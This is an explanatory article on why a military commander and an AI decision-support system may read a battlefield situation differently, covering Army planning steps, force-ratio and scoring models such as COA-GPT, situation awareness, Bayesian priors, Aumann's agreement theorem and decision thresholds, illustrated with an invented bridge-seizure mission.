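# When a commander and an AI system disagree about a battlefield situation: choosing a course of action under uncertainty

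## What does a commander decide, and on which variables?

A military commander's central decision is which course of action to choose. A course of action is one complete option for carrying out a mission, and it sets out who does what, where, when and why. The commander chooses based on an assessment of the ground, the two forces and the enemy's next moves. Staff officers have long prepared such assessments and options by hand. Armed forces now also use decision-support systems, software that describes a situation or recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. Some pick out vehicles in drone video, some estimate what an enemy will do, and a few experimental ones draft whole plans. A commander may therefore receive a second assessment and recommendation that differ from their own.

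### One mission in seven steps

The U.S. Army chooses a course of action through the military decision-making process. Its steps are receipt of mission, mission analysis, the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action, and the production of orders. The Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) describes these steps in detail, and an invented mission can illustrate them. At 18:00 a battalion of three companies receives an order to seize a bridge. The attack must start at 03:00, and the battalion must hold the bridge by 06:00, when the rest of its brigade arrives to cross. Scouts report one enemy company on the far bank.

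Receipt of mission, the first step, is mostly about dividing up the available time. The attack begins nine hours after the order. Army practice leaves at least two-thirds of that time to subordinate units, so the battalion staff has three hours and the companies have six.

In mission analysis, the staff studies the order from above, the enemy, the ground and the resources at hand. An AI system can describe the situation at this stage, for example by marking detected vehicles on a shared map. It can also predict what the enemy company will do, which the intelligence officer has to estimate as well, usually as a most likely and a most dangerous enemy course of action.

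The staff also separates facts from assumptions. An assumption must be likely to be true and necessary for planning to continue. Planners then treat it as a fact, which can hide a good deal of doubt. The U.S. Army gives the example of a division commander who assumes that a battalion will arrive from the United States within 30 days. This assumption depends on five others, about preparation, loading and travel time, usable ports and airfields, the weather and enemy interference. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the battalion would have only about a 59 percent chance of arriving on time.

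Mission analysis ends with the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose and desired end that guides subordinates when the plan fails. It is usually three to five sentences long, and leaders two levels down should understand it. The idea comes from the Prussian reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena. The U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), recounts that the reformers had realized officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Different intents can lead to opposite decisions. If the enemy company leaves the bridge at 02:00, a battalion whose purpose is to destroy the enemy follows the company, while one whose purpose is to open the crossing takes the bridge and stays there.

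The staff next develops options. Option A sends all three companies straight at the bridge. In option B, two companies hold the enemy's attention from the front while the third fords the river upstream and attacks from behind. Each option must be feasible with the resources available, acceptable in its likely losses, suitable (it solves the problem, legally and ethically), clearly different from the others, and complete.

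Generating options is the newest task given to machines. The Army Research Laboratory is experimenting with COA-GPT, which uses a large language model (software trained on large amounts of text) to turn a mission description into proposed courses of action. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, says it produces valid options in seconds and can produce dozens, where a human staff usually produces two or three. Speed and quantity are not measures of quality, which later experiments address. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, expects AI to support and even emulate parts of operational planning, but warns against relying on it uncritically.

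Analysis, the fourth step, usually means a war game played in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. An intelligence officer plays the enemy and tries to win. A moderately trained staff needs 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting position, another 30 to 45 for the first turn, and half an hour for each further turn. One turn on one option could use up half of the battalion's three hours. The time required helps explain why armed forces want machines at this step. In November 2026, a senior U.S. Air Force official predicted that AI would transform war games (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). The game also yields decision points, moments for which the staff writes a rule in advance, such as committing the reserve if the enemy crosses a certain line and the lead battalion is down to 60 percent of its combat power.

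The staff compares the remaining options against criteria that the commander approved earlier, ideally before anyone had a favorite. Software can do the arithmetic instantly, but the result can be misleading. For example, the staff might expect option A to result in 5 casualties and use 4,000 gallons of fuel, and option B to result in 30 casualties and use 3,900 gallons. One common technique ranks the options on each criterion and adds the ranks, with the lowest total winning. Option A ranks first on casualties and second on fuel, and option B the reverse, so they tie at three. Saving 100 gallons of fuel has counted as much as avoiding 25 casualties. The U.S. Army warns against this kind of comparison, in which one gallon counts as much as one casualty. Weighting the criteria can correct the problem, but someone has to choose the weights.

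Approval belongs to the commander, who may accept an option, change it or reject them all. The staff then writes the orders.

Real staffs often fall short of this description. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced an Army handbook meant to reverse negative trends that observers had seen in exercises, and noted that staffs that had practiced beforehand did better. A commander with three hours may skip much of the process, direct the staff to prepare a single option and test it mentally. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced commanders tend to work this way anyway. They match the situation to ones they remember, think of one action and imagine how it would play out. Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this method fails when a new situation differs from the familiar one in an important but hidden way.

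### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists use "risk" when the decision-maker knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes or can estimate them well from past data. They use "uncertainty" when the probabilities are unknown or the decision-maker cannot even list the outcomes. In Army planning, risk instead means exposure to harm or loss, which a staff grades by probability, from "unlikely" to "very likely", and by severity. A commander who calls an attack "high risk" may mean only that failure would cause severe losses.

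Ogîgău-Neamțiu sorts military problems into certainty, risk and uncertainty. A shell's path is nearly certain because a gunner with good measurements can calculate it from physics. Engine failures and the weather fall under risk because planners can estimate their probabilities from maintenance records and forecasting models. Most of what matters in combat falls under uncertainty because an intelligent enemy hides its forces, sets up deceptions and changes its habits once it suspects that someone has noticed them. The U.S. Army adds two sources of disorder that affect both sides: chance, and what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the obstacles that make even simple tasks hard.

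Planners deal with uncertainty by treating it as risk. They write down an estimate of what the enemy will do and carry on as if the estimate were sound. Ogîgău-Neamțiu accordingly describes the planning process as working mainly under risk. Nobody could plan without some such step, but it hides differences in the evidence behind each estimate. A screen shows a 70 percent chance that a truck will complete a journey in the same way as a 70 percent chance that an enemy company will counterattack tonight, though the first may rest on thousands of earlier journeys and the second on a handful of fights against other units.

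### The variables

American officers learn a checklist for reading a situation: mission, enemy, terrain and weather, troops and support available, time available, and civil considerations. The table adds six variables that are only implicit in the checklist or span several of its categories. It distinguishes what someone can measure, what a staff must estimate from evidence, and what remains a matter of judgment.

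| Variable | Measured, estimated or judged | Does it normally exist as data a machine can use? |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The order states the task; its purpose takes judgment | Yes, as text |
| Enemy position and strength | Estimated from sightings and sensors | Yes, with gaps, delays and planted errors |
| Terrain and weather | Terrain measured; weather estimated | Yes, usually the best data available |
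| Own troops | Numbers and equipment measured; skill and fatigue judged | Numbers yes, if units report them; the rest rarely |
| Time | Own timetable measured; the enemy's estimated | Own timetable yes; the enemy's only as a guess |
| Civilians | Numbers estimated; reactions judged | Partly; census data age quickly once people flee |
| Force ratio | Calculated from own strength and estimated enemy strength | Yes, with every error in the enemy estimate |
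| Supply | Stocks measured; consumption estimated | Yes |
| Morale | Judged | Rarely, and then through crude substitutes |
| Enemy intent | Estimated from signs, then judged | Only the signs |
| Legal limits | Written rules and no-fire areas; judgment in applying them | The rules and map lines yes; their application only in part |
| Political cost | Judged | Almost never |

Myers (2026), in *The Army wants its units to use more data*, reported that many U.S. Army units are not built to use data the way the Army wants, although speakers from the service and from industry thought AI might move intelligence faster between levels of command. A decision-support system in such a unit would have less information than its designers intended, even if the data existed.

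The force ratio is less exact than it appears, and the U.S. Army calls comparisons of combat power "subjective at best". Army planners start from historical minimums: three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack, 2.5 to one for a hasty attack, and one defender to three attackers for a deliberate defense. Yet the Army puts a defender's chance of beating a force three times its size at slightly over 51 percent, so an attacker who just reaches the three-to-one minimum has about an even chance. The outcome then depends largely on factors in the "judged" rows, such as the quality of leaders, morale, and the effect of earlier fights.

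The variables also affect one another. The battalion at the bridge has three companies against one, which meets the minimum. If it waits until 05:00, a tank company could join it and raise the ratio to four to one. But if a second enemy company arrives at 04:30, the ratio will be only four to two, below the minimum for even a hasty attack. Even if no enemy reinforcements come, a two-hour attack starting at 05:00 would take the bridge an hour after the brigade needed it, too late for the better ratio to help.

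Supply can impose the same kind of limit. In one Army planning example, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel, enough to maneuver for another 24 hours. Its planners request 400,000 more and draw a line on the map that the brigade will not cross if the fuel doesn't arrive. Adding up points for each option hides such limits, because a high score for strength can offset a low score for timing. In the field, a missed deadline may cancel every other advantage, so planners test whether an option is feasible before they score it.

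### What numbers gain and lose

Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian, made one of the most ambitious attempts to calculate the outcome of battles. In its simplest form his model gives each side a combat power

P = S × V × CEV

where S is the strength of the force and its weapons, V stands for circumstances such as terrain and defensive posture, and CEV is the "combat effectiveness value", a figure for the quality of the troops. The side with the larger P should win.

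In an invented example, the attackers have a strength of 3 and their other terms are all 1, so their power is 3. The defenders have a strength of 1 and a factor of 1.5 for prepared positions. If the two sides' troops are equally good, the defenders' power is 1.5 and the attackers have a two-to-one advantage. If the defenders' effectiveness is 2, their power is also 3 and the attackers have no advantage, even though the forces and positions are the same. The formula is useful because it makes a planner state how much better the enemy's troops would have to be to upset the plan, but it can't show how good they actually are. Dupuy calculated effectiveness for past battles by comparing the actual result with the one the other terms implied, and a commander facing a new enemy has no result to compare.

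The case for such models is still respectable. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, cites Christopher Lawrence's work on 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, which supports the use of force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates. He also reports objections from the Hungarian officer Z. Jobbagy, who wrote of the "frustrating intangibility" of the human factors, and from South African operations researchers, who found mathematical discrepancies in Dupuy's formula for effectiveness. Gallitelli would use the models to judge how large a force a task needs, but would not trust them to predict who wins. One table in his paper is less fair to Dupuy, because it marks friction as absent from the model although Gallitelli's text lists it among Dupuy's factors.

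Robert McNamara's record shows a different danger. As U.S. Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, he introduced budgeting methods modeled on those of his former employer, the Ford Motor Company. They helped a fragmented department by letting officials compare military programs that served the same goal. In Vietnam, however, captured ground was a poor indicator of who was winning, and the number of enemy dead became a leading measure of progress. Units inflated the count to please their superiors. Even an accurate count would have been inadequate, because it could not measure how determined the Viet Cong were to go on fighting. In a later study by General Douglas Kinnard, as Gallitelli relates, only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success.

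Gallitelli sees the same fault in COA-GPT. By his account, the program's main score awards 10 points for eliminating enemy forces or seizing key terrain and deducts 10 for the loss or retreat of friendly units. If points are counted per unit, a plan that takes the bridge without a fight scores 10, and so does a plan that takes it, destroys two enemy units and loses two friendly ones. Few commanders would call those results equal. The comparison with Vietnam is limited, because a simulator's casualty counts are accurate and aren't distorted by pressure to please superiors. But COA-GPT's designers, like McNamara's analysts, had to decide how much weight to give a loss, and every total the program reports reflects that decision.

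### Four things to disagree about

Decision theory gives a compact way to sort the disagreements that can arise. For each option *a*, a decision-maker multiplies the worth of every possible outcome by its probability and adds the results:

expected worth of *a* = Σ p(outcome | *a*, facts) × v(outcome)

The best option has the largest sum. If two parties apply this rule correctly and still choose differently, they must differ on at least one input: the facts, the probabilities p, the list of options, or the worth v of the outcomes.

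At the bridge, the commander and the system might disagree about a fact, such as whether one enemy company or two now hold the far bank. Another drone flight could settle that. Or they might agree that one company is there but disagree about the probability that a second will arrive by 04:30. Nobody can observe that in advance, though reports of movement on the road would bring their estimates closer together.

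A disagreement about options arises when one party is considering an option that the other is not. The system may have found a ford that the staff overlooked, or the commander may know that the brigade would accept an hour's delay if asked, which no database records. Once both parties consider the missing option, they may agree.

Reconnaissance cannot settle what an outcome is worth. Whether holding the bridge by 06:00 justifies 25 more casualties depends on the purpose of the operation. The commander's intent provides part of the answer, and whoever has the authority to accept the loss must decide the rest.

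Army planning has a place for each of the four, in its lists of facts and assumptions, its estimates of risk, its set of options and its weighted criteria. But a comparison sheet then compresses them into one total per option. A system might prefer option A because it has a different count of enemy vehicles, or only because it weighs casualties differently, and the total would look the same. The U.S. Army tells staffs to discuss any significant disagreement over the recommended option with the commander. It also tells them to show the commander the raw figures and the definitions behind the scores. The commander needs both to find out which of the four is in dispute.

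## Why do a commander and an AI system read the same situation differently?

Suppose the commander at the bridge expects the enemy company to withdraw before dawn, while a decision-support system gives a 70 percent chance that the company will stay. A reading of the situation is an account of what is there and an estimate of what the enemy will do. Readings differ for several reasons, and more reconnaissance removes only some of them.

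The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them, into three levels. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarizes them as detecting the elements of a situation (perception), combining them into an interpretation (comprehension), and predicting how the situation will develop (projection). At the bridge, perception might mean detecting six armored vehicles and two trucks on the far bank. Comprehension would mean concluding that engineers from the trucks are preparing to demolish the bridge, and projection would mean predicting that the enemy will blow it up and leave by 04:00. Each level depends on those below it, so the commander and the AI system may disagree about the 04:00 prediction because only one of them has detected a truck.

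### Different inputs

Decision-support systems work from whatever arrives as data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Its models identify vehicles and structures in images and search text for clues to the location and intent of hostile groups. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a plan for the Brazilian armed forces in which an AI agent would compare the two sides' capabilities using intelligence databases and catalogs of friendly equipment.

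A commander handles far less data than an AI system but hears voices over the radio, walks the ground and talks to the officers who wrote the order. At the bridge, a database might list the third company at 95 percent strength. Its captain reports no problems, but in a flat voice that the battalion commander recognizes as exhaustion. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from medicine. A doctor learns from a patient's reaction to touch, which is hard to encode for a model, while the model draws on data from many more patients than the doctor will ever see. The system at the bridge may likewise have processed forty hours of drone video that nobody on the staff had time to watch.

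These differences affect what the commander and the AI system each perceive. They are easy to overlook because an empty road and a road that no sensor covers can look the same on a map. The Brazilian plan would have the agent point out gaps in sensor coverage. Without such a warning, a commander whose scouts have heard engines on a road that no sensor covers may take the blank map as evidence that the scouts are wrong.

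### Old data and changed conditions

Data can also be out of date. If the drone last passed over the far bank at 20:00, the map may still show a full company there, even though scouts saw half of it leave at 22:00. This error in perception is easy to correct if the map shows the time of each sighting.

Training data go out of date less visibly. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that identifies flooded buildings in overhead images. If it were trained on Houston, it would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. The paper also notes that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. In war, a model that learned to recognize tanks in summer may miss them under snow, a failure of perception. A model that learned an enemy's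 habits early in a war may predict withdrawals that the enemy no longer makes, a failure of projection. Operators cannot always easily tell that a model's performance has declined.

A commander's experience can become outdated in the same way. After years of fighting insurgents who usually slipped away when outnumbered, an officer may expect the company at the bridge to withdraw too, even though it belongs to a regular army and has orders to hold.

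### Labels and stories

A commander and an AI system may interpret the same current data differently. An image-recognition system produces labels, positions and scores, such as six armored vehicles at 0.9 and two trucks at 0.8. Software might summarize them as "one mechanized company, defending". The commander may see the same eight vehicles as part of a sequence of events, in which the trucks arrived after dark and parked beside the bridge supports, and the armored vehicles then turned to face the road out. That sequence suggests to the commander that the enemy plans to destroy the bridge and leave. The disagreement is about what the enemy is doing, so counting the vehicles again will not settle it.

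People, like machines, can label a situation without constructing a story to explain it. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports on U.S. Navy officers directing a ship's air defense. When the officers assessed a situation, 87 percent of their information exchanges involved matching what they observed to events they had experienced before, and 12 percent involved constructing a new explanation.

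People can also hold on to their first interpretation. In the Navy's test scenarios, some teams kept their initial assessment of a threat whatever new information arrived. To counter this, Morrison and colleagues designed a display that listed, for each aircraft or ship, the evidence for and against the current assessment, the missing information, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. Such a display gives a commander more information for questioning an assessment than a label alone does.

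### Recognition, statistics and text

Commanders and AI systems also reason differently, which affects both comprehension and projection. The main account of how experienced commanders reason comes from firefighting. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study for the U.S. Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents. The interviews covered 156 decision points. The researchers found signs that an officer had compared options at fewer than 12 percent of them. At over 80 percent, the officer recognized the situation as typical and knew a typical response.

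Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these results. In this model, cues remind the expert of a familiar type of situation and a typical action, which the expert then tests in imagination. The expert takes the action if it works, modifies it if it has a flaw, and turns to the next most plausible action if the flaw can't be fixed. The commander at the bridge might remember a river crossing from an exercise, imagine the third company using the ford, realize that its vehicles could not climb the far bank in the dark, and choose another exit. The commander stops at the first workable option and may never find out whether a better one existed.

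The study relied on the officers' memories, though most of the incidents had happened within the previous year. The researchers also had to infer many of the alternatives, because the officers rarely felt they were choosing between options. Later work found similar patterns in military command and other fields.

A statistical model also draws on past cases. Engineers give it labeled examples, and an algorithm adjusts numerical weights until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model then applies the same weights to every new case. A program that predicts withdrawals might always combine force ratio, fuel and recent losses in the same way, while a tired commander might weigh them differently from one day to the next. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment that shows how much such inconsistency reduces accuracy. Twenty-nine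 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

Experts have an advantage when a case fits no familiar pattern. A commander may find it odd that a company guarding a bridge has posted no sentries at the ford, and start looking for an explanation. A classifier with a fixed set of labels will assign one even when none fits, unless its designers gave it a way to reject unfamiliar cases.

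Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, and further training shapes how they answer. They can set out an argument and compare a dozen options where a recognition-primed expert considers one. But a model's answer about the bridge depends on the information its users and connected databases supply. Probasco and colleagues worry about products offered for everything from identifying enemy units to directing remote vehicles, because operators will tend to use them for untested tasks. They do not object in principle to using language models in military decision support.

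Some systems still apply rules written by experts. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes this older approach as reliable and easy to interpret. If a rule equates ten armored vehicles with a company, a commander who knows that this enemy's companies are down to six vehicles can find the rule and see why the system's count of companies is too low. The commander couldn't trace the error this way in a learned model, because its weights aren't written as readable rules.

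### Can either party learn from war?

Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Klein, who studied the successes of experts, agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes warfare and poker as regular but still very uncertain. Good moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing success. On this view, war provides valid cues, but officers get few chances to learn them. A poker player sees thousands of hands, while an officer may command a battalion in a few real battles or none, and may never find out why an enemy withdrew. *The 7-Step Model*, a U.S. Army monograph, adds that forces may meet unknown enemies with unfamiliar tactics, and that promotion puts even experienced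 officers in new situations. It therefore supports keeping a deliberate planning process alongside officers' ability to recognize familiar situations.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, a commander who suspects that a village is hostile and raids it repeatedly may create hostility that seems to confirm the suspicion.

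Expertise is also often uneven. In a review that Kahneman and Klein cite, the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among test pilots and photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. A battalion commander who has watched many river crossings may be very good at estimating how long a company needs to ford a river but bad at judging what an unfamiliar opponent intends.

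Kahneman and Klein also set conditions for replacing human judgment with an algorithm: a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and little chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. Vehicle recognition can meet most of these conditions, since people can label large numbers of images and check the results. Predicting enemy intent meets few of them because past battles differ greatly, their records seldom establish what a commander intended, and enemies adapt. A program could practice on millions of simulated battles and get immediate feedback, but it would learn the patterns of the simulator, which may differ from those of real combat.

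Both the commander and the AI system are therefore less reliable at projecting enemy intent than at tasks with frequent practice and clear feedback. Machines may still do better where cues are weak but stable, because statistical methods can detect faint patterns and use them consistently. Kahneman and Klein also expect machines to do better in highly predictable work, where people fail because their attention lapses.

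### Priors and objectives

Two parties can receive the same evidence, reason correctly and still reach different probabilities because they started from different priors. A prior is the probability given to something before taking the evidence at hand into account. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose scouts at the bridge hear engines, and this is four times as likely if a second enemy company is coming as if it is not. A commander who initially thought a second company was 40 percent likely, or odds of 2 to 3, should multiply those odds by four to get 8 to 3, which is 73 percent. A system that began at 10 percent, or 1 to 9, should move to 4 to 9, which is 31 percent.

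The commander and the system can disagree without either making a mistake, because they may start from different priors. The commander's prior might come from knowing how this enemy usually defends bridges, and the system's from the share of past fights in which reinforcements arrived. Which prior is better depends on how closely those fights resemble this one. People often give base rates like the system's too little weight. The psychologist Paul Meehl found that clinicians consistently neglected them when discussing individual patients. Priors affect projection most directly, but they also affect comprehension, such as when someone must decide whether a blurred shape is a tank or a tractor.

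A difference in objectives can look like a dispute about facts, even though objectives are not part of situation awareness. For example, designers must choose how probable it must be that a person is hostile before a map marks them as an enemy. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also marks more civilians. Suppose the system and the commander both estimate a 40 percent chance that a person is hostile. If the threshold is 30 percent, the map shows an enemy, while a commander who requires 80 percent sees an unidentified person. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns that system design can contain political and ethical choices that commanders cannot see. The threshold would be such a choice, and it would affect how everyone who relied on the map saw the situation.

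### How each party expresses doubt

A commander's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the pieces of information fit together, even if each piece is weak. A commander may feel certain that the enemy is leaving because three reports agree, even though all three came from the same farmer. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he could foresee how each would perform, but results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

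An AI system's confidence score also needs checking. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that 70 percent of the things it rates 70 percent likely happen. A vehicle detector calibrated on summer images may be overconfident in winter. A language model can fluently state "70 percent", but only comparing many such statements with outcomes will show whether its figures are reliable.

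Displays can hide remaining uncertainty. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* describes military decision-support systems as limited by the lack of an effective way to show uncertainty. If the same red symbol marks both a tank seen a minute ago and a doubtful shape seen at dusk, the user cannot tell them apart. Failing to convey uncertainty can affect all three levels of awareness and create false disputes. A commander who says "they're staying" and a screen that shows a 70 percent chance of that may reflect the same estimate.

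More data would not always make the estimates certain. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's next move to predicting a coin toss. Repeated tosses can establish that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but not how it will land next.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a theorem that helps to sort these causes. If two people have the same prior, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence. "Common knowledge" means that each knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

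In the bridge example, the commander and the system both start with a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a second company is coming. The commander's scouts hear engines, which is four times as likely if a company is coming, so the commander moves to even odds, or 50 percent. The system has video of an empty stretch of road, which is half as likely if a company is coming, so its odds fall to 1 to 8, or 11 percent. Anyone who knows the shared prior can work backward from 50 percent to the factor of 4, and from 11 percent to the factor of one half, without being told about the engines or the video. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both parties should multiply the original odds by both factors, which gives 1 to 2, or 33 percent. In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that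 person knows.

To prove this, let P be the set of situations that common knowledge leaves open, and divide it according to what the commander might have observed. If it is common knowledge that the commander's probability for the event is q₁, it must be q₁ in every part of P. The event's probability given P is an average over those parts, so it is also q₁. Dividing P according to what the system might have received shows in the same way that this probability is q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

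The theorem implies that if two parties still disagree after a full exchange, they have information they have not shared, different priors, or a fault in how one of them updates. The captain's exhaustion is an example of unshared information. The fights in the system's database give it a different prior from the commander's. A commander who keeps an initial assessment regardless of new evidence is updating badly, and so is a model that treats snow-covered tanks as bare ground. The theorem covers only probabilities, so it does not apply to differences in objectives.

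Two parties who only tell each other their probability estimates may not share all the information behind them. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who initially considers every bias equally likely should put the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds after seeing one head, or after seeing three heads and one tail. A system's "67 percent" might similarly rest on one sighting or on four. Aumann showed that two parties who keep revising and exchanging their estimates will eventually agree, but a system that only displays a score cannot receive the commander's reply.

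*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman, 2014) identifies four further assumptions in the theorem's proof. It must be common knowledge which prior the parties share, that both follow Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that both update only on true information. Lederman constructed cases in which the parties share a prior and update correctly on true information, yet openly disagree because one of these assumptions fails. At the bridge, the assumptions may fail because a commander rarely knows a system's prior and cannot rule out that the enemy has planted some of its data. The commander may then reasonably keep a different estimate even if the system has made no error. Doubt about how the other party reached its number therefore belongs in the diagnosis as a fourth entry.

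Collina and colleagues replaced perfect rationality with a weaker requirement, that each party's predictions be right on average given its own current prediction and the other's last one. The two parties' predictions then come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of days, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds of conversation. Coming within 10 percentage points on 90 percent of days could take up to 1,000 rounds, though many conversations could be much shorter. But the guarantee also requires a long series of cases with known outcomes, which a battalion, unlike a hospital, does not have.

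A commander and an AI system can agree without having pooled what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) discusses conditions under which agreement does prove that they have. Suppose the enemy will fire a green or a red flare, and one color means "attack tonight". A prisoner tells the commander which color means an attack, while the system's camera records a green flare. If both colors and both meanings were equally likely beforehand, each party alone puts the chance of an attack at 50 percent. Exchanging these probabilities changes nothing, but if they exchanged their evidence, they would know whether an attack was coming.

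### The argument over Clausewitzian judgment

Some writers think commanders and machines differ in kind, so they would still read situations differently even with better data and longer exchanges. These writers appeal to what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to quickly grasp the truth of a confused situation. He thought it depended partly on talent and partly on experience and education.

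*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues broadly against machine judgment. The OODA loop is U.S. Air Force officer John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd put most weight on orientation, in which people interpret what they observe through their culture, experience and present circumstances. The article argues that machine learning finds patterns in past data but lacks this context, and that its predictions deteriorate when data are sparse or manipulated. War makes this worse because, in Clausewitz's words, "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts." The article also separates prediction from judgment, which includes applying the commander's intent, the law and ethics.

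However, a machine with suitable cases might also learn *coup d'œil* if it is recognition learned from cases. Kahneman and Klein endorse the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". There is also evidence that experts overrate their own judgment. A review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found mechanical predictions more accurate than clinicians' in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8. Those fields have many similar cases and clear outcomes, so the results do not apply directly to battle, but they do show that a professional with a richer picture of a case often forecasts no better.

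Wood and colleagues object to arguing about "AI" in general, since a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another. For example, the 2022 article's description of learning as finding patterns fits an image classifier better than a language model that can draft and criticize a plan. Some claims in favor of AI also go too far. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement that AI could change military calculations by "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment", but no amount of data could do that when the opponent has yet to decide on a next move. They infer that humans must still exercise judgment. However, the commander can't reliably predict the enemy either, so this limit alone does not show that people forecast better than AI systems.

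The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Whether a commander or a machine better predicts an enemy's withdrawal is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by task and system. But a record of accurate forecasts would not settle how many casualties the bridge is worth, and the defenders of *coup d'œil* have a stronger case on that question than when they claim that machines can't predict.

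Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop judgment by practicing it, and that routinely deferring to a system deprives them of that practice. An officer who has spent years approving a system's estimates would have had little practice at forming a different one when the system is wrong. This argument would hold even if machines forecast better. They also fear that if many headquarters use similar models, they will all miss the same surprises.

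## When does a different reading lead to a different choice?

A commander and a decision-support system can read a situation very differently and still favor the same course of action, or agree on the situation and favor different ones. An invented example, simpler than the battalion's mission, shows how.

A unit has to cross a river tonight by either a bridge or a ford. Taking the bridge is worth 100 if it is undefended, because the whole unit crosses quickly with its vehicles, and 0 if the enemy is defending it, because the attempt fails. The ford is slower and is worth 60 whether or not the bridge is defended. Let p be the probability that the bridge is defended.

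### The decision threshold

The expected value of each route is the probability-weighted sum described earlier:

expected value of the bridge = (1 − p) × 100 + p × 0 = 100 − 100p

expected value of the ford = 60

The bridge is the better choice when 100 − 100p is more than 60, which means p is below 0.4. The value 0.4 is the decision threshold, the probability at which the best course of action changes. It depends only on the stakes. Choosing the bridge over the ford gains 40 points if the bridge is open and loses 60 if it is defended, so the threshold is 40 / (40 + 60) = 0.4. A staff can therefore calculate it before the first report on the enemy arrives.

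There is a standard way to obtain scores like the ford's 60, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. The staff sets the best result at 100 and the worst at 0, then asks the commander what probability of the bridge being open would make the bridge and the ford equally attractive. If the answer is 60 percent, the ford is worth 60. A more cautious commander might answer 80 percent, making the ford worth 80, so the score already includes the commander's attitude to risk.

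A commander who crosses the river only once can still choose by averaging over the possible outcomes, provided that the commander has a probability worth trusting. The economist G. L. S. Shackle disagreed with this kind of reasoning, holding that statistics about many trials are irrelevant to a single one. In his example, two cricket captains throw a die once, and Australia bats first on a one and England on any other number. Shackle thought that nobody could say which team would bat first. Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, replied that most people would happily bet on England, even though there is only one throw.

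### Three disagreements

Suppose the commander puts the chance that the bridge is defended at 0.3 and the system puts it at 0.1. The bridge is then worth 70 on the commander's estimate and 90 on the system's. Both figures are above 60, so both parties favor the bridge. Although the commander's estimate is three times the system's, either one leads to the same order.

If the commander's estimate is 0.5 and the system's is 0.2, they make different choices. The bridge is worth 50 by the commander's estimate and 80 by the system's, so the commander takes the ford and the system recommends the bridge. Their choices differ because the threshold lies between the two estimates. The size of the gap has little to do with it, since estimates of 0.05 and 0.35 would lead to the same choice, while 0.39 and 0.41 would lead to different ones. A disagreement that close to the threshold hardly matters, though,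 because at 0.41 the bridge is worth 59, only one point less than the ford.

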